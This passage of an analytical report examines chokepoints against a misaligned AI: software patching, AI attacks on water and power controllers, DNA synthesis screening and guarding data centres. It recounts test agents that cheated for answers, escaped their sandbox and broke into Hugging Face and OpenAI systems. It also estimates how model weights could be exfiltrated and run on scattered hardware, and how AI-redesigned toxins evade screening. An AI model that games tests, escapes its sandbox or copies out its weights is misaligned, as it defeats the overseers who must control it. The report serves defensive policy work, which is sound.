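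When findings are sent out without a human check, maintainers have to do the checking themselves. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they reviewed, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic therefore began sending unchecked findings to projects that asked for them. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from this service when VulnCheck looked. Its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

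Organisations that own the code can patch it faster. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source projects, partly to automate more of the patching.

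AI can write patches too, but someone has to make sure they don't create new security holes. The Hacker News cites research in which roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. Those were general programming tasks, so the rate for patches may differ. TNW (2026) reports that a person must approve every proposed patch from the Mythos scans.

Even a perfect patch has to be installed by the people who run the equipment. Suppose a flaw in a pump controller takes 30 days to find, seven to check and 14 to fix. The 14 days match the average Anthropic reported in May for serious flaws, and the other figures are invented. A waterworks that uses the controller installs updates only during its yearly maintenance shutdown, so a fix that arrives at a random time waits six months on average. The whole process takes about 233 days. If AI cut finding, checking and fixing to one day each, it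 would still take about 185.

Releasing the patch also makes the wait more dangerous. With open-source software, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong, and an AI can help turn that difference into an attack. People who find flaws usually withhold the details for about 45 days after a patch appears, but the code change is still visible, and 45 days is much shorter than the waterworks' six months.

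Operators have reasons to be slow to install patches. A failed update can interrupt the water supply, industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, and many utilities lack the staff to test every change. Writing patches faster does not solve these problems.

### How well AI attacks power and water systems

Obscure equipment used to give slow operators some protection, since an attacker might have to buy a controller or study its manuals to learn how to misuse it. Several tests in 2026 measured how much of that work AI can now do.

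One of them dealt only with planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, describes research by the cybersecurity company Frenos on ten models, which it did not name. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets and asked it to piece together the steps needed to reach a particular objective. Out of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 required a complete attack plan:

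| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best American model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

The foreign downloadable model matters most for differential access, because no developer can take it back or vet its users. It succeeded in more than a third of its attempts, better than some frontier models. Frenos used a simple setup, so better tools might raise these scores. But a real attacker would have to gather the information that the researchers supplied and then carry out the plan.

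The consultancy Booz Allen tested whether models could do that on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical machinery. In one case they went from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The laboratory had a path for them to find, whereas CISA's testers found no path to the control devices in the November 2024 test.

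AI models also get further in simulated cyberattacks when they use more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network that took 32 steps and one on an industrial control system that took seven. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used during an attack produced roughly the same further progress, with no sign of levelling off. According to Anthropic, AISI later found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

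Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one WAGO industrial controller so that it worked on another WAGO model. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, says the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the controller permanently disabled. That result might satisfy a saboteur, but an AI that wanted to run the plant would need the controller to keep working.

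Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been modest. In August 2026, American officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device involved in a series of attacks on water systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, hackers backed by Iran reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity supply. Experts told Sabin that AI was helping attackers exploit old weaknesses with less time and expertise, but had not fundamentally changed how they got in.

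An attack on 11 and 12 October did more damage by targeting refrigeration controllers, which few officials would have listed. Someone changed the controllers' defrost settings at more than 700 French shops, causing fires and ruining food. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) puts the food losses in the tens of millions of euros and reports that France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It is unclear whether AI played any part, but the same article reports that the number of servers running ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that breaks into systems largely by itself, doubled in a month to nearly 3,000.

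### Who benefits from a shared fix

Repairing shared code avoids much of the trouble that officials had with lists of assets. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers patched it without anyone having to work out which devices mattered, and the patch is available to a town waterworks as well as to a bank.

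Some fixes protect users without any action on their part. When Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, repairs its own servers, its customers benefit at once. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, which normally updates itself. For software like this, the fourth step takes days at most, and giving the strongest AI to a few large maintainers first is an efficient way to defend everyone else.

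Operators of industrial software, however, make up much of the group that stays exposed. Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same program, and 950 update within a week while the other 50 take a year. A criminal who wants as many victims as possible has lost 95% of them, but an attacker who wants to hit one working water plant has lost very little if the 50 include a few waterworks. That attacker may also have learned what to look for from the publicity around the patch. Attacks then shift towards the operators with the least help.

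Leaving the flaws unfixed would still be a mistake, because as strong models spread, attackers will find many of them without waiting for a patch to reveal them. Operators who are slow to install updates benefit more from measures that don't depend on any particular update, such as disconnecting controllers from the internet and requiring a second proof of identity. The French refrigeration controllers were reachable online, so a patch might not have stopped someone from changing their settings.

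VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck regards this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Giving defenders early access has a more basic weakness against a misaligned AI. Defenders get the model before its general release, but the model can act as soon as its developer starts running it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still under evaluation. Vetting customers keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it doesn't stop the model from using its own skills.

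A misaligned model that Anthropic or its partners used for the repairs would be in an even better position, because it could leave a useful flaw out of its report or put a subtle new one into a patch that thousands of organisations then install. Human approval is the main safeguard, but the people who give it are already overloaded. A second model from another developer could check the first one's work, though it might share the same blind spots.

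A clean scan also doesn't stay reliable for long. Mozilla searched one version of Firefox for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, and two versions later Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many. If the next model improves by a similar amount, it will find flaws in code that maintainers now have good reason to think is secure.

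## DNA synthesis: screening orders at the step a biological weapon must pass

An AI system can find and exploit a software flaw entirely by computer, but if it designed a virus or a toxin, someone would still have to physically make it. The design would be a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters that make up DNA and its close relative RNA. Most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, researchers design a sequence on a computer and order it like any other laboratory supply, and a company makes the DNA and ships it.

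DNA synthesis, which turns a file into a molecule, is the clearest physical chokepoint proposed for biological weapons. A US government advisory board recommended focusing on it as early as 2006. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that AI now affects nearly every stage of developing such a weapon, from the first idea to dispersal, but that researchers still see synthesis as the key place to intercept misuse. Experts therefore identified what to guard much more easily than the officials who compiled lists of infrastructure did, though guarding it has been harder than identifying it.

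### How companies screen an order

A company can check both the sequence and the customer. It checks the sequence by running software that compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, the software flags the order if its best match in the database is a known sequence of concern, and can clear it otherwise. To check the customer, staff confirm who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

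A company needs both checks because many people have good reasons to order DNA from dangerous organisms. If a vaccine laboratory orders an influenza gene, the software should flag the order. Staff can then ask for evidence that the laboratory is genuine and has approval for the work, and ship the DNA if the evidence is sufficient.

DNA companies began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s. Their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), set common standards, partly to stop customers from searching for a company that didn't screen. It also had to build a shared database, because government lists of dangerous organisms and toxins don't specify their sequences, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Companies that don't want to develop their own software can buy screening from specialist firms, nearly all of them American.

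The screening software flags harmless sequences from regulated organisms, which wastes staff time. It can also clear a hazardous sequence that is unlike anything in the database.

### A virus from 1918

In late 2023, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the industry, with the FBI's approval, by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. That virus killed more than 50 million people. The students used a false name and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Esvelt, who led the team, told a Senate committee that 36 of the companies shipped DNA, enough in total to make the virus three times over (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). Only one company noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Quillette's *AI and the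 Bioweapon Threat* (2026).

Belonging to the IGSC, the trade group, made almost no difference to whether a company shipped the fragments. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test shipped them. So did 24 of the 25 other companies.

The students had disguised the sequence they were ordering, which made the test harder than screening routine orders. They also received DNA, not a virus, and making a virus from DNA takes skill. But even without better sequence screening, the companies could have noticed that the delivery address had no laboratory.

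Neither the students nor the companies broke the law. Esvelt said the companies didn't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers, but nobody would tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate.

### Redesigned toxins and a repair

Some proteins, such as ricin, are deadly poisons. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function. Two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, also tested whether screening software would recognise a toxin rewritten this way.

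In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report generating about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and testing screening software on them, entirely on computers. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the software flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned ones. After the makers of the screening tools updated their software, it missed about 3% of the variants.

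Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the variants would still have been poisonous. Some of the variants the software missed may have been harmless.

The team worked confidentially for ten months on the repair and sent it to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. One improvement to a shared screening tool can protect every company that uses it, but it doesn't help companies that don't screen orders.

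Horvitz later tested four of the repaired tools on shorter pieces of redesigned proteins (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, 2026). Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers new screening methods urgent because AI design tools keep improving.

A 3% miss rate is better protection for DNA synthesis than for a website, because each failed order can expose the person who placed it. AI agents can attack a website repeatedly for a few dollars, so the same miss rate would protect it poorly. Someone who ordered 30 different designs would expect the software to flag about 29 of them, and the first few flags could prompt an investigation. But this works only if companies report the orders they flag. If a company turns a customer away without reporting it, the customer can try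 elsewhere.

Screening also has to account for new sequences designed with AI. Zakaria and colleagues cite work in which AI models helped design working viruses that infect bacteria. A database of known threats is less useful against a design that doesn't closely resemble anything in it, so some researchers want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles.

Developers of design tools could also mark the designs their tools produce. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's trial of a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins. Screeners could use such a mark to recognise where a design came from. The method works only if the designer uses a tool that adds the mark, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to use one.

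### The law in late 2026

American policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen orders. President Trump ordered a tougher replacement in May 2025, due within 90 days. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

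NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
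- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also send test orders to suppliers instead of taking their word that they screen, which addresses the weakness the MIT students exposed. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against their whole university.

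The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both markets may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. NIST's part also depends on money that Congress may not provide, and a later president can change the policy.

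Congress could close the gap with a law. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers. According to Senator Cotton's office, the bill's supporters include the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. In November, NTI urged Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term.

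Other governments have gone less far or have yet to finish:

| Place | What the rules say | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers | Binding in stages until October 2027; private buyers are outside |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
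| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers, published in October 2024 | Voluntary |
| China | No national screening policy | Large suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke say they follow the trade group's standards |

American rules can affect foreign companies, which must follow them to keep their American customers. Buyers in the United States purchase about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The November policy covers only part of that market, so it affects fewer orders, and even covering half would leave an attacker many other suppliers to choose from.

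### Suppliers, helpers and other ways to make a pathogen

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. True coverage is probably higher, since some companies may screen without advertising it and the count gives small and large suppliers equal weight. But small suppliers still matter, because an attacker needs only one that will fill the order.

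Companies that skip screening can also charge less and deliver faster. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because responsible companies pay for a safeguard that their least careful competitors undermine. This helps explain why an industry would ask to be regulated.

Sentinel Bio, which funds pandemic prevention, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out this goal and a second one, that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. With 700 suppliers, 80% coverage would still leave 140 that didn't screen fully. The group therefore also wants to make it hard for outsiders to find out which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty could deter an attacker who fears being caught, though an AI with time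 to study the market might gradually reduce it.

Screening is also weaker against people companies have good reason to trust. Unless an AI could direct an automated laboratory, it would need people to do the physical work. Esvelt told the Senate in 2024 that thousands of skilled people could make infectious viruses from synthetic DNA, including some that might cause pandemics. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a campaign group's brief, estimates that about 100,000 people can engineer pandemic viruses. On either estimate, an AI would have many candidates to persuade, pay or deceive.

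Someone using a false name might fail a good customer check, but a scientist with a real job and the right approvals would probably pass. Defenders then have to rely on the scientist's colleagues and employer to notice anything suspicious. The American penalties give universities a reason to watch for this, since one employee's conduct could lose them money.

Not every dangerous pathogen has to start with a DNA order, either. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports an objection from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Synthesis is a chokepoint for a weapon that exists only as a computer file, which is where an AI would most naturally begin, but it is less of one for someone who already has a dangerous organism.

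### Machines that move the chokepoint

A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site, instead of ordering DNA from an outside company. CEP's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) says a design can then go from AI to protein with "no gatekeeper required".

The defence then has to move from the companies that sell DNA to those that sell the machines that make it. The 2024 American framework covered the sale of synthesisers. The November 2026 policy goes further by barring new machines from running any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, and it allows offline use only under limited conditions that NIST has checked. The EU's proposal would also require machines to have built-in screening.

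These rules are meant to put a checkpoint inside each machine, where it is harder to guard than at a company that screens orders. The owner can examine the machine in private for as long as they like, and the checkpoint depends on software that may contain flaws like those AI models now find in large numbers. A supplier that discovers a weakness in its own screening can fix it the same day, but a manufacturer has to get the fix onto machines in many laboratories.

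Synthesisers already in use are another gap. Gronvall notes that the American policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to, so a machine bought before the rules took effect could remain outside them for as long as it works.

The stability condition fails here because DNA synthesis, though still necessary to the weapon, can move from a few hundred companies to thousands of rooms. FAS's *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that governments lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep pace as the technical barriers fall. The American policy calls for a review at least every four years, which may be too slow if machines that make DNA become cheap and common.

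### Power without a pathogen

Even with perfect screening, a misaligned AI could gain power without using biology, by stealing money, taking over computers, winning the trust of officials or accepting authority that people chose to give it. A pathogen is also a poor means of control. An AI could use one to threaten governments or to kill the people who might stop it, but an epidemic would also kill the workers who keep its power stations and data centres running. The AI would need those workers unless machines could replace them.

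Screening therefore can't be a complete defence against a takeover, though it could be one of several guarded steps. Its supporters argue more modestly that checking DNA orders is a cheap way to make a pandemic less likely, and that a pandemic could kill millions of people whether an AI, a terrorist or a careless laboratory caused it.

Screening does seem to cost little. Zakaria and colleagues put the world market for DNA synthesis at $5.95 billion in 2026. If screening added 5% to the price of every order, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would cost about $300 million a year. The $1 billion for protecting 100 American substations is over three times as much, although most of that would be a single payment. Zakaria and colleagues also cite analyses for Britain and the EU that found doing nothing would probably cost far more than screening. But Esvelt expects the American policy to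 create a huge amount of work for universities' biosafety officers.

The displacement argument from the power grid is weaker for DNA synthesis. An AI blocked from making a pathogen might still take control through fraud or hacking, but that kind of takeover need not begin with a pandemic. Screening can therefore save many lives even if it doesn't change who ends up in power.

That case has persuaded many of the companies involved. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies had an obvious interest in supporting a safeguard that other firms would operate, but they were also asking for a check on what people could do with their own AI products.

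Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccine research and for preparing hospitals. Like the smaller chlorine pump at the waterworks, these measures limit the damage without requiring defenders to find every possible route of attack. A vaccine would work just as well if the virus came from an old synthesiser or from a supplier that never checked the order.

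## AI developers and data centres: guarding the place where a misaligned AI starts

Screening DNA orders only protects against routes to power that need a pathogen, and guarding substations or payment firms is similarly limited. But a misaligned AI would have to run on a computer whichever route it took. It would need specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. In 2026 the most capable models run in data centres that a few companies own or rent. Defenders could therefore guard those data centres instead of trying to list everything an AI might attack.

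The argument goes like this:

1. A misaligned AI can do nothing without chips, electricity and a copy of its weights.
2. The models most able to take power have these only in a small number of known data centres.
3. The people who run those data centres can watch what a model does, keep its weights from leaving and switch it off.
4. So if they do this well, they can stop the AI on any route to power, including routes nobody has thought of.

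None of the earlier cases has anything like that last clause. These chokepoints are also easy to identify, because the companies know where their own data centres are. The argument fails if a dangerous model can run outside those buildings, or if the people inside them don't notice what it is doing.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares containing an AI at its source with hardening the things it might attack. Hardening is a far bigger job, but if it worked, it would also stop a person who used an AI to seize power. It would also protect against models that anyone can download, which containment at the source does not cover.

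### How concentrated the chips, power and weights are

Only a handful of companies build the general-purpose models that other industries' software depends on, according to *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Johnson reports that the leading AI companies and most of their computing resources are in the United States. The chip industry is even more concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, has long been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan has made most of those chips.

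Whoever controls the chip factories can limit how many chips exist next year, but not what people do with the ones already installed. Governments could track installed chips by monitoring shipments and inventories, or by requiring a feature that reports each chip's location. They would then know which buildings to guard, but not who was using the chips inside. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese state and used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. An AI with some money and a false identity could try to rent computers the same way.

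A large data centre depends on particular substations and transformers, which may make electricity a better chokepoint, but cutting the power to one site stops only what runs there. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once.

The weights are the easiest of the three to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it would take about 22 hours over a good home connection of 100 megabits per second, and about 13 minutes over a data-centre link a hundred times as fast.

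A developer could respond by limiting how much data can leave the building, but that is hard when it has many customers. If a company sends out a billion four-kilobyte answers a day, its normal traffic is four terabytes, enough to hide four copies of the file. The company would have to set limits on individual machines and check what they send, which takes more work than monitoring the building's total outgoing traffic.

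### Small models and scattered hardware

A model that has left the data centre still needs hardware to run on. The table gives a rough estimate of how much, assuming one byte per parameter and ordinary graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The estimate excludes the extra memory a model needs while running.

| Parameters | Memory needed | Graphics cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 2 |
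| 200 billion | 200 GB | 9 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 42 |

The smallest of these models would run on one well-equipped home computer. The largest could run on 42 cards in 42 homes, but very slowly, because the cards would have to pass their results to each other over the internet. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers an AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices and accepts that the computing and the delays might both be excessive, but such an AI would still be running.

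Training a better model this way would be harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that AI clusters work as one synchronised machine, so losing even 0.1% of the data sent between computers can stall a training run. So an escaped AI could probably survive on scattered hardware long before it could improve itself there. Guarding the big data centres would limit how capable the AI became, even if it did not stop the AI altogether.

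Models with downloadable weights pose a more basic problem because there is no single place to guard. The Frenos tests showed that some of them can already plan cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

Defenders can argue that the strongest models appear first inside a few companies, so whoever guards those companies always has a better model than the one loose on the internet. That helps if defenders use the better model and if it is as good at stopping attacks as it is at carrying them out. A waterworks that installs updates once a year would still benefit little. Guarding the companies therefore protects against each model for a limited time, which defenders have to use to prepare for when anyone can run a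 similar one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 models left the place where their developer was supposed to be guarding them. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, and most of the trouble came from a research model that it never meant to release. The tests were supposed to keep the models off the internet. They got onto it anyway and entered systems belonging to three organisations:

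- OpenAI itself, where they compromised part of the company's internal research systems;
- a customer of the cloud company Modal, which was running an application there for a related hacking test;
- Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

The agents were trying to get the answers to a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly assumed the marking system would also check how they had found it. The days they spent breaking into another company therefore did not improve their scores.

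OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet when they should not, but the people who later handle the incident don't grasp what it means |
| 9–13 July | Agents enter the Modal customer's application and then Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents return to OpenAI's own networks and gain administrator control of a research cluster |
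| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, which links the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to its own AI system, which sorts through security alerts and found a pattern among them. The agents' activity was conspicuous, and Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

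The investigators then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, a gap that developers' vetted-access programmes for defenders are meant to close. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. A reader commented under the disclosure that four small desktop machines would be enough to run it. Downloadable models weaken the case for guarding a few data centres, but in this case one let the victim work out what had happened.

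The most important detail for the holding condition is where OpenAI had applied its protections. It had safeguards on the models it offered to customers and monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The federal agency in CISA's July 2024 test had left a similar gap.

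A company can fix this failure, and OpenAI says it has started to. It now requires monitoring whenever models of this strength use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The end of the incident also gives some support for guarding the source. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its training. It did not have to hunt for copies across the internet first, and it did not report any theft of the weights. A model that had moved to rented computers would have been much harder to stop.

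### Whether any list would have covered the path

The systems the agents passed through were probably not on any government's list of critical assets. Outsiders can't be certain, because part of the American record is classified, but a research cluster, a cloud customer's test application and a site for sharing models all seem very unlikely to have met thresholds written for mass deaths and evacuations. The 55 functions include supplying information technology, which covers all three organisations but is far too broad to have drawn anyone's attention to them.

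A careful analysis inside each company might have done better. OpenAI would surely count its weights among its crown jewels, and perhaps its research cluster too, and Hugging Face would count its main servers. But nobody would have picked the Modal customer's application. The agents found no answers there, but they kept it as a base for later attacks, much as the intruders in CISA's tests made good use of systems that mattered to hardly anyone.

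The incident is weaker evidence about whether an AI could take power. The agents were trying to get a better test result, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they were trying to gain lasting control over anyone. They were also badly organised. Some got in each other's way, some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

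Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that incidents like this lead to AI systems overthrowing governments by force, because seizing that kind of power is much harder than hacking companies. Steckler also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident and holds the opposite view. Cotra worries that as an AI company hands more of its work to agents, a rogue group of them could gain control of the company and the development of its later models. Governments and armies might by then depend on those models.

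Cotra's route would not need an escape. The AI would stay in the guarded data centre and gradually take over the guards' work. The July agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems, which makes the first step look more plausible, but briefly administering a cluster gives far less control than running a company whose staff still make the decisions. We can't tell from the incident how much further an AI that wanted power would have got. The agents' thousands of failed actions gave Hugging Face plenty to notice, and a more patient AI might have acted more quietly and taken longer to detect.

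### The proposal to designate the AI sector

American officials divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and AI is not one of them. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the president to add it. The group's definition of the sector covers organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. That includes models and their weights, data centres, makers of specialised chips and platforms that deliver AI to customers. The sector would include OpenAI, and probably Hugging Face and Modal.

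CISA has a framework with four tests for a new sector, and the proposal argues that AI passes all of them:

- **It is a coherent sector.** Its parts work together to provide a common function.
- **Disruption would do serious harm.** The armed forces, banks, drug regulators and grid operators all use AI.
- **Existing rules leave a gap.** No agency has authority over the sector's risks as a whole.
- **Coordination would help.** A company can protect its own systems, but its protection stops at its own perimeter.

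In 2024 the Biden administration decided not to designate space systems or the bioeconomy (the industries that use living things to make products) as critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposes a sector for AI, replies that AI has distinctive risks, such as the theft of weights, the poisoning of training data and flaws that spread from one model to everything built on it. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy better than the objection to space, because much of the proposal is evidence that AI, like space, is already part of many sectors, including government, finance and energy.

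Designation would give the industry a lead agency, duties to report incidents and a place in national risk planning. The proposal would also have the government identify systemically important AI companies, and it calls for Congress to order audits of data centres' physical, computer and staff security. Johnson adds that designated industries can get free help responding to incidents, along with security software and threat warnings.

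Two former officials described the practical difficulties to Johnson. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted that departments would fight over which should lead, since Commerce and the Treasury have both had prominent roles in AI policy. He expects the government to cover the leading models one day, but perhaps through existing sectors such as information technology. A new programme called ANCHOR-CI already lets CISA's director add individual companies to those sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. But he thinks the 16 existing sectors work so unevenly that telling a 17th to work like the others would not mean much.

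A misaligned AI raises a different objection, because the proposal is mainly about outsiders who want to steal, corrupt or disable American AI. That threat is real, and in March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. But defences against outsiders would not have stopped the July incident, which began inside a developer's own tests. Staff checks and incident reports would help against both kinds of threat. A duty to report might have brought OpenAI's warning signs from late May to the attention of someone outside the company, if the rules had counted a model's unauthorised internet access as an incident.

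Some other measures could make a misaligned AI harder to stop. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that the government make data centres a sector of their own and have more of them built, so that AI services keep going when one fails. Spare data centres are a sensible defence against Iranian drones, but they also give an AI more places to run, and authorities would have to reach all of them to shut it down. Spare treatment plants had the same drawback in the city water example. A government that designates AI to protect it from being shut down ought to decide at the same time how the government itself could shut it down.

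### Who the experts thought was responsible

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated infrastructure providers, which include data-centre companies, as the least vulnerable to AI risks of seven kinds of organisation or group. On a scale from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable), these suppliers of computing, cloud services or data had a median of 2 on most of the 24 risks. The exceptions were environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, security flaws in AI, and dangerous capabilities.

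The experts also gave these companies comparatively little responsibility for dealing with the risks. They put most of it on the developers of general-purpose models, who scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and on governments and other rule-makers.

The survey behind these ratings defined vulnerability by how exposed an organisation was and how much harm it would suffer, not by how useful it would be to an attacker, so data centres could still need guarding. If a misaligned AI rented computers under a false name and paid its bills, the cloud company would lose nothing and would have little reason to look closely at a good customer. A company that expects no harm and bears little responsibility is unlikely to guard against such an AI, even if it can shut the computers off.

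The experts answered in late 2025, before the attack on Amazon's data centres and the Hugging Face incident, either of which might have changed some of their ratings. The July incident still fits the rest of the pattern quite well, because the developer was the one with the power to prevent and end it.

### Switching off a model in a known building

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the electricity to a data centre, even if they knew it held a model that its developer couldn't or wouldn't stop.

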